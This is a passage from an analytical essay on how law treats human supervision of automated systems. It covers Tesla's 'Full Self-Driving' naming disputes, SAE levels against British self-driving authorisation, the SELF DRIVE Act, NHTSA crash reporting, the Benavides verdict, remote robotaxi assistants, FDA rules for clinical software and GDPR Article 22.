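China's industry ministry had already told carmakers in April 2025 not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving". Tesla first sold its system in China as "FSD Intelligent Assisted Driving" and later dropped "FSD". Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD 'Tesla Assisted Driving' in China* reports that the company changed the name again in May 2026, to "Tesla Assisted Driving". Tesla's Hong Kong site continued to sell "Full Self-Driving".

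Germany objected to the name "Full Self-Driving" while Tesla was seeking approval across the European Union. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla offered to adopt "Tesla Assisted Driving" in talks with the transport minister in September. On 6 October the ministry said in a published statement that the old name was misleading, because the system does not take over the whole driving task and the driver remains fully responsible. By 9 October, Tesla had changed the name in Europe. The German broadcaster n-tv ran the story, *Tesla nennt Fahrassistent nicht mehr selbstfahrend* (2026), under a line that translates as "more honest name in Europe".

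The rest of the marketing changed much less. Lambert found that the new German page was a translation of the American one with a different product name. It still described a car that would drive its owner "almost anywhere" under active supervision, and it ended with a section called "The future is autonomous". If the AAA Foundation's experiment is a good guide, this language could undo some of the benefit of the new name.

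In the United States, Tesla kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". American and German drivers may therefore be about equally responsible for watching the road while using systems whose names suggest opposite things. Researchers have another chance to test how a name affects people who already own the car, though they would have to allow for differences in software, rules and driver training.

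### Advertising to older drivers

In November 2026 a dispute arose over Tesla's American advertising to older people. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a company video from July in which Lois, 93, visits her family in a Tesla and says, "I don't have to wait for someone." In March the company had posted a video of an 87-year-old with the message that its self-driving system "can give you back your freedom". But Tesla warns on its support pages that the system cannot replace an attentive driver.

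The critics argued that slower reactions or poor eyesight make people want such a car and also make them worse at supervising it. Osmonbekov quotes two of them, both personal injury lawyers who may profit from suing Tesla, but the argument does not depend on their motives. She also cites University of Iowa research that found drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. Federal investigators are examining Teslas that ran red lights with the system on, so drivers may have to intervene in some of the places where older drivers are least able to.

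Musk's claim that the system makes older people safer could still be right for some of them. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and an older driver catches 70% of these mistakes. One then gets through about every 33,000 miles. If the driver alone would make one every 20,000 miles, the system helps. If they would otherwise have accepted a lift from someone who makes fewer than one every 33,000 miles, the system puts them in more danger.

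An advertisement about regaining freedom seems to appeal partly to people who have given up driving or are about to. For them, using the system should be compared with getting a lift, taking a taxi or staying at home, rather than with driving the same car manually. Staying at home also has drawbacks, and someone who understands the risk of using the system might reasonably accept it. But they need to know that they will be the driver, and a video of somebody enjoying the trip does not make that obvious.

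### When one car has both kinds of feature

Mode confusion is a wrong belief about what a machine is currently set to do. It becomes a problem as soon as one car has both supervised and self-driving features. ETSC also uses the term more broadly, for drivers who think an assistance system can fully control the car.

A car might drive itself on motorways in dry weather and offer supervised driving everywhere else. Its owner is reading on the motorway when rain begins and the car issues a transition demand. She takes the wheel and drives for ten minutes. When the rain eases, she presses a button, expecting the self-driving feature to come back on. The road is still too wet, so the supervised feature comes on instead. The car steers just as smoothly as before, so she doesn't notice the difference and picks up her book. Nobody is watching the road, even though the advertisements were honest and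 she knows the law.

| Feature that is on | What the person thinks is on | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised driving | Self-driving | Nobody watches for the software's mistakes |
| Self-driving | Supervised driving | The person watches unnecessarily |
| Nothing | Either feature | The car drifts or slows until the person notices |

A person who thinks a feature is on when everything is off will usually find out quickly. The owner with the book may not, because the supervised feature can drive well for hours, and better software makes her mistake harder to notice. In Britain, a driver has immunity only if an authorised feature is actually on, so the law treats her as an ordinary driver even if her mistake was honest. A court might still consider a confusing display when deciding whether her driving was careless.

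Even rare mistakes of this kind can matter. If a million cars each change mode four times a day and drivers misread one change in 10,000, they misread 400 changes every day.

People may judge their role partly by what their hands are doing. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compared two forms of partly automated driving, one in which the person and the car steered together and one in which control passed between them. One participant reported that letting go of the wheel when the car took control reduced their sense of responsibility. Some felt more responsible when they distrusted the system. These individual comments don't show how common the effect is, but they suggest a use for ETSC's hands-on rule. If supervised driving always required hands on the wheel and self-driving never did, drivers could feel which feature was on. The United Nations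 amendments that allow hands-free supervised driving on motorways remove that cue on the roads where self-driving features are likely to arrive first.

Interviews with owners could reveal how these mistakes happen. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with 17 Tesla users about moving between the supervised system and ordinary driving. All had used the system for at least six months, so their answers are a poor guide to what a new owner or someone in a hire car would misunderstand. Their cars also had no legally self-driving mode to confuse with the supervised one.

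Driver monitoring should catch many of these mistakes. In a car that follows Regulation 171, a person who starts reading during supervised driving gets a warning within five seconds, which is a strong hint that the self-driving feature is off. But someone who is sure reading is allowed may dismiss the warning as a fault. The warning would work better if it identified the mistake, for example "Self-driving is off. Watch the road."

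Designers could also stop the car from switching directly between the two features. After a transition demand, the person would have to drive manually for a while, then use a different control to turn on supervised driving. This makes the change of role hard to miss, but it removes help with steering and speed during the first seconds of manual driving, when the driver's control is unsteady. Keeping automatic emergency braking on throughout could reduce that danger without giving the driver the impression that the car is doing the driving.

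## Does the line change what manufacturers build and who pays for crashes?

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission expected their line to reward companies for building cars that nobody has to watch, because only those companies could sell cars in which people are allowed to read on the way to work. But critics of the Level 2 loophole expect the line to reward companies that stop just short of it, because they can sell most of the same automation and leave the customer responsible for the driving.

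Each prediction could be right about some companies, because the choice depends on money. Let p be the extra price buyers will pay for a car they needn't watch, and F the cost of developing such a car and proving that it is safe. Let c be the expected cost of crashes per car, and s the share of that cost that courts already make the company pay when a driver is supervising. If the company pays for every crash once nobody has to watch, and the crash rate stays the same, removing the need to watch is profitable if it sells more than

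F / (p − (1 − s) × c)

cars. Suppose F is $900 million, p is $3,000 and c is $1,200. A company that pays nothing while drivers supervise would have to sell 500,000 cars to break even. If courts already make it pay a third of the crash costs, it would need about 409,000. But if the car drives itself only in slow traffic and buyers will pay only $1,000 extra, the company that pays nothing today would lose money however many it sold.

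The law can change each of these numbers. A ban on calling supervised cars self-driving probably raises p, because rivals can no longer advertise the same thing. Requiring more evidence of safety raises F, and verdicts against the makers of supervised cars raise s.

### Who decides which side a car is on

Two companies could sell cars with identical software, able to drive across a city in daylight, including junctions and roadworks, at different SAE levels, because the levels depend on the role the maker intends for the person. A car is Level 2 if its maker tells customers to supervise at all times, and Level 3 if its maker tells them they may read until the car signals them to take over.

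| What the company claims | United States, using SAE's levels | Britain, once its Act is fully in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer must supervise | Level 2, so the customer is driving | No authorisation, so the customer is driving |
| Nobody needs to supervise, and this is true | Level 3 or above | Self-driving, if the Secretary of State agrees |
| Nobody needs to supervise, and this is false | Level 3 or above, at least until a regulator or court intervenes | The Secretary of State should refuse, so the customer is driving |

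*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* quotes guidance in which NHTSA accepts that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to an average driver.

British authorisation is much better at stopping companies from claiming too much than from claiming too little. An official can reject a car that isn't safe without human monitoring, but the process starts only when a company puts its vehicle forward, and the statutory test refers to what the maker intends. A company that is content to leave its customers in charge never has to apply. The marketing offences discourage this, since such a company can't call its car self-driving, but they don't prevent it.

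### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

American federal law may soon attach more consequences to SAE's levels. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Congressman Bob Latta introduced in February, covers automated driving systems, which it defines by two conditions. The hardware and software must be able to perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis, which the city car can do. The system must also meet the definition of Level 3, 4 or 5 in the April 2021 edition of J3016, and the company avoids that by telling customers to supervise. NHTSA might argue that the instruction was a pretence, but it would need evidence of what the designers intended.

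A company whose system meets the definition must prepare a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover the sensors and backup equipment, the operational design domain, the hazard analysis and the criteria the company used to decide that the system was good enough. It must also explain how the car detects cyclists, emergency vehicles and school buses. A Level 3 system must give the person enough time to take over and must stay in control until they do.

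The company would have to finish the safety case before selling the car, but would give it to NHTSA only on request. Brooks, criticising an earlier draft, called it a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". That describes the incentive fairly, although a company would still have to worry about what investigators might find in the document after a crash. Level 2 cars would need no safety case, even though they may use the same software.

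In return, the bill would let companies leave out manual controls that exist only for a human driver, such as a steering wheel, in vehicles that only a Level 4 or 5 system will ever drive. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a similar NHTSA proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. A Level 3 car would still need these controls, because somebody may have to take over and brake. Its maker would pay for a safety case without saving on hardware, so the bill may encourage companies either to stay at Level 2 or to go straight to Level 4.

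A separate bill on trucks would have a similar effect. It would require a human in the driver's seat of any Level 3 truck and count time spent monitoring an automated truck as driving time (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). If officials treat standing by as monitoring, a haulier who buys a Level 3 truck would still pay a driver and get no extra hours from them.

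For Level 2 cars, Congress is mainly considering ways to inform drivers better. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) would require owner's manuals to explain what a partially automated system can do and which parts of the driving remain the driver's job. It also includes a part based on the Know Before You Drive Act. That proposal would ban claims that could lead a reasonable person to mistake driver assistance for automated driving, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026).

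The full committee approved this second bill by 48 votes to 1, while the SELF DRIVE Act passed a subcommittee by only 12 to 11, according to the bill tracker congressdocket.vercel.app. Briceno, a Fox News reporter, quotes Tesla and Honda supporting the SELF DRIVE Act. Tesla's support fits either prediction, since the company wants to sell a robotaxi without pedals and its supervised cars would stay outside the bill.

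The SELF DRIVE Act is not yet law. Peters and colleagues report that in June 2026 the two parties had not agreed on it, but the committee's leaders hoped to add it to a five-year, $580 billion package of transport spending. *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reported in July that the House would not vote on the package until after its August break, and Congress was still working on it in mid-November. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the House transportation committee after the Democrats' midterm victory, does not intend to start over. But if the present Congress does not pass the SELF DRIVE Act before it ends in early January 2027, somebody will have to reintroduce it.

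### What federal crash reports can show

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 or automated driving systems. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* explains that the duty applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company therefore can't avoid reporting just because the system switched off, or the driver grabbed the wheel, a second before impact.

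Since a 2025 rule change, companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised this change. Companies must still report the crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. A Level 2 car could now run a red light and wreck another car without the crash appearing in the data, as long as no air bag inflated and nobody died or went to hospital.

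The reports are good for finding patterns. NHTSA says in a filing on omb.report that they may reveal common features among crashes or systematic problems with a particular system, either of which may point to a defect. Five similar collisions with parked fire engines would be a good reason to investigate, even if nobody knew how many miles the cars had driven.

Comparing companies is much harder, because the data collected under the order do not include the miles each system has driven. If one company reports 100 crashes in two billion miles and another reports 20 in 200 million, the company with fewer reports has twice the crash rate. Companies also differ in how they learn about crashes. Suppose two fleets each have 100 reportable crashes. One company's cars send data automatically, and it learns of 90, while the other relies largely on customer complaints and learns of 30. The company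 with better data then looks three times as dangerous. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, so some totals can exceed the number of crashes.

Brooks complains that companies can black out large parts of their reports without a reasonable claim that the information is confidential. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal American crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on, and question how much the public can learn from the redacted records. If a company hides its description of a crash, outsiders can't tell whether its car drove through a stop sign or was hit from behind by a drunk driver.

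The data do not reliably show whether the driver was watching, which is their worst gap for a law about attention. A crash with an attentive driver suggests that the software did something too sudden to correct or that the driver did not expect to have to act, while a crash with a sleeping driver raises questions about the monitoring system. A regulator would fix these problems differently, but the crashes may look identical in a public spreadsheet.

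### Federal investigations

NHTSA can order a recall of a Level 2 car without the SELF DRIVE Act, because its recall power covers defects in any motor vehicle. In December 2023, after an investigation of more than two years, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. The agency later opened another investigation into whether the changes had worked.

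In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. Six of those reports, which companies filed under the Standing General Order, described cars that entered a junction against a red light and crashed. Investigators were still examining such cases in November 2026. NHTSA has also been investigating BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, after fatal night-time collisions with stationary vehicles, and moved that case to a more advanced stage in January 2025.

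In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed some of the reports behind these investigations months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delay to a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

Makers of supervised cars are regulated, but mostly under a standard that NHTSA applies after something has gone wrong. The SELF DRIVE Act would add a duty that makers of cars at Level 3 and above must meet before sale. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. If those rules apply only at Level 3 and above, building cars at those levels becomes more expensive.

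### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee was legally the driver, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on a road it was not designed for and had done too little to keep drivers watching.

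In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), says Tesla was ordered to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The $43 million was Tesla's third of roughly $129 million in total compensation.

McGee's responsibility did not settle Tesla's, because they had different duties. A driver has to watch the road, while a manufacturer has to sell a reasonably safe product and give adequate warnings. Both can breach their duties in the same crash, and a civil jury can divide the fault between them. Even a law that clearly makes the person in the seat the driver leaves product liability open unless it addresses that separately.

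Tesla owes $243 million for the crash, even though the supervising driver was mostly at fault. If it had accepted full responsibility for the driving and paid all the compensation, the crash would have cost it $129 million, so s in the formula above is about 1.9. If that were typical, companies would save money on crashes by removing the need to supervise, contrary to the usual assumption about the loophole.

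The Miami award probably isn't typical, and it may not survive. California juries cleared Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the Miami judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial judge should have applied a cap in Florida law. A cap based on Tesla's share of the compensation would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. A cap based on the full compensation would be about $387 million and would not reduce the award. The appeal was still pending in July.

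Florida's legislature could also change the rules for later cases. 凤凰网 describes a bill that would have limited the liability of makers of advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. It stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again. A lobbying firm that represents Tesla in the state had recently begun working on liability for driver assistance, which suggests that Tesla does not think its customers' duty to supervise protects it enough.

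### The moral crumple zone

People like McGee can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When a system fails, the person nearest to it can similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

In 2018, for example, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety management, including its failure to deal with its test drivers' complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but they charged the woman in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

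But Vasquez was looking at her phone when her job was to watch the road, and McGee chose to look for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. This reply to Elish also has some support from ordinary owners' experience. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* describes 103 interviews with users of Tesla's systems. Some knowingly used the systems in ways Tesla did not intend, while others used them in unsafe situations because they lacked experience or did not understand the limits. Blaming the design entirely would treat these groups alike and give someone who tricks the steering-wheel sensor less reason to stop.

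The interviewers attributed the misuse to the system's design rather than to reckless individuals. This seems too generous to people who knew what they were doing, though a choice can be both blameworthy and predictable. The Miami verdict reflects this fairly well. Asking how the car responded to inattention, as Koopman proposes, would help juries divide the fault.

Elish's argument is strongest in criminal cases, where courts can't divide guilt as easily. The British immunity removes the problem for a user-in-charge, but not for somebody supervising a Level 2 car. The legal scholars Rachum-Twaig and Perl propose a separate legal role of "supervisor", whose liability would depend on whether the system gave adequate alerts and information. This would protect drivers from liability for failures they could not have noticed. However, supervisors are there largely to catch mistakes that the software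 doesn't detect and so can't alert them to. If the lack of an alert were always a defence, drivers could wait for one, as in a Level 3 car, even though Level 2 software isn't built for that.

### Which prediction fits the record

Among cars that people buy for themselves, the record so far favours the critics of the loophole. Mercedes and BMW have dropped their Level 3 features, while Mercedes and Tesla are extending supervised driving to whole journeys. By one count, cars with Level 2 systems rose from 2.9% of new American sales in 2019 to about 46.5% by mid-2022. (Another count puts the 2022 figure at 85%, so a lot depends on which systems one includes.)

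Robotaxi companies, by contrast, have crossed the line, and the formula helps to explain why. At $20 an hour, drivers for a taxi that runs 16 hours a day cost about $117,000 a year. Removing the driver is worth far more to a fleet than a few hours of reading are to a commuter, so Waymo had good reason to cross the line. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission were probably right that companies will pay to remove the need to monitor when the reward is large enough.

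It is harder to show that the law caused either result. Supervised driving is cheaper to develop and works on more roads, so companies might have preferred it under any rules. The reported reasons for dropping Level 3 included cost but not liability. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that cost came from legal duties, and most claims settle privately. Tesla, for example, settled in 2024 with the family of Walter Huang, who died when his car hit a motorway barrier with Autopilot on. Without those legal costs and settlement amounts, outsiders can't estimate s well enough to tell whether lawsuits already make the loophole expensive.

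Britain will provide a better test once companies can apply for authorisation. Researchers could count how many apply, and compare what the same companies sell in Britain and in countries with no such scheme. They should also look for cars that a company sells as needing a supervisor even though they meet the British safety standard without one in its own tests. A few such cars would be much stronger evidence of the loophole than the growth of Level 2 sales.

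## Remote operators, medical software and automated decisions

Someone in an office may watch a driverless taxi on a screen, doctors use software that suggests treatments, and bank staff sign off on loan refusals that a computer has recommended. Lawmakers have written rules for all three settings that depend on human attention. A company can often avoid the stricter rules for the machine by adding a person, so it matters what that person does.

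### Driving, watching and advising from a distance

A remote driver steers and brakes over a data link. A remote monitor leaves the driving to the software but watches through the car's cameras, ready to step in. A remote assistant waits for the car to signal for help. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. An assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to carry on.

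The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission classed remote driving as human driving, with overwhelming support from the people they consulted. Remote monitoring was harder to classify. In December 2020 the commissions provisionally proposed that a car could count as self-driving even if someone in an office monitored its movements and surroundings, as long as that person didn't steer or brake.

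A significant minority of respondents found this counter-intuitive. Monitoring a car from inside would have stopped it from being self-driving, but doing the same job from an office would not. Several developers suggested distinguishing instead between watching in real time to take over in an emergency and responding to a car's queries. They said that assistants do not monitor the car but are receptive to its alerts, much as a user-in-charge is to a transition demand.

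This persuaded the commissions. Their final test is whether the car is safe and legal with nobody monitoring it, and it applies wherever the supervisor is. This seems right, because a pedestrian in front of the car is no safer if the supervisor is in an office. A remote supervisor probably has a harder job, with a narrower view and a delayed picture.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Status under the British test |
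| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote driving | Steers and brakes over a data link | Not self-driving |
| Remote monitoring | Watches live, ready to step in | Not self-driving, though the commissions first proposed otherwise |
| Remote assistance | Answers when the car asks for help | Can be self-driving, if a licensed operator oversees the journey |
| Safety driver on board | Watches the road, ready to take over | Not self-driving |

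A company could also combine these arrangements, with software driving most of the route and a remote driver handling a difficult part. The commissions would allow this if the operator explained in its safety case how it would do so safely.

Cases are borderline when an assistant only gives advice, but bad advice could kill somebody. For example, a self-driving car may ask for help because it can't identify a bag. If the assistant says the bag is empty but it contains concrete, the car may hit it. P3 Mobility, which responded to the consultation, thought the car should check whether the advice gives it a safe and legal path. That check works if the assistant draws a path through a parked van, because the car can detect the van. It is less useful for the bag, which the car couldn't identify.

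Some requests call for a judgement about the law. Driving on the pavement is illegal in England, but the authorities do not enforce the ban against drivers who have a good reason, such as letting an ambulance through. Of 124 respondents, 70 thought automated vehicles should also be able to drive on the pavement for such reasons. Several wanted this only at low speed or with a human's approval.

Assistants may make these decisions in poor conditions. Distance is hard to judge on a flat screen, and remote staff report boredom, distraction and motion sickness. The commissions pointed to air traffic controllers, who must have a half-hour break during or after every two hours of work. They also warned operators to hire enough staff for peak demand, because a flash flood could make many cars ask for help at once. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put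 out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited.

Countries disagree about whom to regulate. Germany requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", who must be a licensed driver and a qualified engineer or certified technician. The British commissions preferred to license the organisation, which buys the screens, sets the shifts and decides how many cars each person handles. They rejected a new criminal offence for individual assistants because it could put the blame on overworked staff and deflect attention from their employer. Such an offence would make an assistant an obvious candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone.

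An operator, unlike a driver, can follow many rules about training, breaks and staffing, so regulation by degree suits a control room better than a private car. But a bright line based on whether a person must monitor the system is still useful, because it determines whether the software has to be safe without anyone watching.

### What Waymo and Tesla disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing the next day that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines.

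Waymo (2026) later reported that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, which drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. That amounts to 11,760 hours of assistants' time a week, or less than two minutes per ride. The cars drive about ten miles per ride, including empty trips, so the assistants cannot be watching every car all the time.

This supports the company's statement, quoted by Futurism, that its service "does not rely on remote drivers" and that its software can use or reject advice from remote assistants. It does not show how often the cars need advice, and Hawkins (2026), in *Robotaxi companies won’t say how often remote operators intervene*, reports that the companies refused to disclose this. If a car asks for help every 100 miles, Waymo's assistants answer 40,000 requests a week, and a 1% error rate would mean 400 wrong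 answers, compared with four if a car asks every 10,000 miles. A regulator needs to know roughly how often the cars ask for help and how often the software catches the errors.

The companies also give their remote staff different powers. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped vehicle. Hawkins reports that Tesla is the only company that says it lets remote operators control a vehicle. According to TechSpot, Tesla told California's utilities regulator that its robotaxi service relies on drivers in the cars as well as remote operators in the United States. In Britain, anyone who took control of a car remotely would face the same criminal liabilities as other drivers for that part of the trip.

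Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that remote staff do not need a full set of controls to count as drivers. He thinks one could treat a Waymo car as dropping to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help, then returning to Level 4. This description is fair if the assistant has to notice hazards during that time, but less convincing if the car keeps detecting them itself. Suppose an assistant approves a path round roadworks and a cyclist then rides into that path. If the car would brake without further help, the assistant was only advising it. Outsiders can't tell whether it would brake from the number of staff, but a regulator could test this on a track.

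Markey was also concerned about delays in the link between car and operator, which he said vary widely (Carrier Management, 2026). A car at 30 miles per hour travels almost seven metres during a half-second delay, so a remote driver could be steering around a pedestrian who has already moved. Unpredictable delays can be worse than steady ones, which people can learn to allow for. An operator identifying a bag for a stationary car can tolerate much more delay.

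*Remote Backseat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that reliance on remote staff raises questions about how autonomous these cars are. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on a bill. The British commissions recommended that operators run their control centres from within Great Britain, because it would be extremely difficult to hold an overseas centre to account. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines, so if ministers adopt that condition, the company might need a different arrangement for the London service it is preparing.

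### The driver in London's first robotaxi

Transport for London approved a one-year trial of Uber and Wayve's service, with up to 15 cars operating as minicabs, each with a licensed driver. Wayve (2026) called it Britain's first autonomous ride-hailing service and described the trips as "supervised autonomous rides". Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly's transport committee, said the cars would start "without actually operating in fully autonomous mode" (London Assembly, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*, 2026).

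The government guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) explains that the driver in trials of this kind is responsible for the vehicle, as any other driver would be, so the vehicle is not legally self-driving. Under SAE's levels, which depend on what the designers intend, the same car could be a Level 4 prototype. The British classification is more useful for deciding who must pay attention, because this driver has to monitor the car passively, which people do badly.

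The marketing may have to change when Britain's restriction on the word "autonomous" takes effect in January 2027. If passengers count as users of the vehicle, a press release like Wayve's could then be an offence.

Removing the driver requires separate approvals for the car and the service. The Vehicle Certification Agency assesses whether the car can safely and legally drive itself. Until the 2024 Act is fully in force, a car that passes goes on the list of self-driving vehicles under the 2018 Act. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency decides whether to permit the service, but Transport for London must consent. If Transport for London does not respond within six weeks, the law treats it as having consented. As of 1 November, the London cars still carried licensed drivers, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

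A minicab driver also notices when a passenger is in trouble. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found no convincing proposals for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency. A car could pass the self-driving test and still leave a passenger having a heart attack with nobody to help. Under the 2024 Act, the licensed operator will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey without a driver or user-in-charge, so somebody will have to look after the passengers even if nobody has to watch the driving.

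### Software that a doctor can check

In the United States, software that advises doctors can escape regulation as a medical device if the doctor is able to check its reasoning. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does not review exempt software before hospitals use it. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

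- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

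A program that recommends an antibiotic can be exempt from medical device regulation if it shows the doctor the guideline it followed, the patient's allergies and the relevant test results. An equally accurate program that makes the same recommendation but shows only the drug's name is a medical device.

The last condition concerns what a doctor can do and what the maker intends, so software can qualify even if many doctors never check its recommendations. A doctor who receives 60 recommendations in a shift and needs three minutes to review each would spend three hours reviewing them. Most doctors would probably check the surprising ones and accept the rest. SAE's levels have a similar weakness, because they record the role a driver should play even if real drivers don't play it.

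In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the exemption narrowly because it was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, especially when there is little time to think. Software was generally a device if it gave a single specific instruction instead of a set of options, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease, or supported an urgent decision.

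Software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was a borderline case. Many American hospitals were already using a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records systems, without FDA clearance. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

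A doctor could look at the patient after each alert, but had nothing to review when the model missed a case. Being able to check the software's advice therefore protects patients much more against bad recommendations than against missing ones. The 2022 guidance treated sepsis prediction software as subject to regulation. In 2023 a coalition of software companies and other interested groups petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance, arguing that it regulated software Congress had meant to exempt.

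The FDA loosened its position in January 2026. Under the revised guidance, it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change is reasonable in that adding a worse drug to the screen would give the doctor only the appearance of a choice. But the software's maker will usually be the first to decide that only one option is appropriate. The agency still expects urgent decisions to leave doctors too little time for independent review.

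Such software is still legally a device, but the FDA has announced that it will not enforce the rules. Developers can base their plans on this announcement, but the agency could reverse it more easily than Congress could change the statute.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

Software that reads medical images cannot use the exemption, even if it shows how it reached its result. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the image. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

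The company tested the system on patients at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 whose results the researchers could analyse, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%).

If 1,000 people took the test and 100 had the disease, the software would find about 87 of those 100 and miss 13. It would also send about 95 healthy people to a specialist, who would probably correct the mistake. Nobody would routinely check the 13 missed patients until their next test. The system therefore has to be accurate enough without human review, especially when it reports that nothing is wrong.

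This is close to the British test for cars. The FDA judged the software on what it could do without a specialist checking its results, so accuracy figures for doctors using it as an assistant would not have been enough. The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that makers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for how those systems perform, and his company took out malpractice insurance. The company's role is therefore similar to that of the British authorised self-driving entity.

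The time available to correct a mistake varies widely. Diabetic retinopathy usually develops over years, so a patient whom the software wrongly clears may still get treatment after the next test, though some will lose sight in the meantime. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian can hit them before anyone has a chance to correct the error. Sepsis is in between, since a few hours' delay can kill.

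### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of an online loan application. Organisations may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result.

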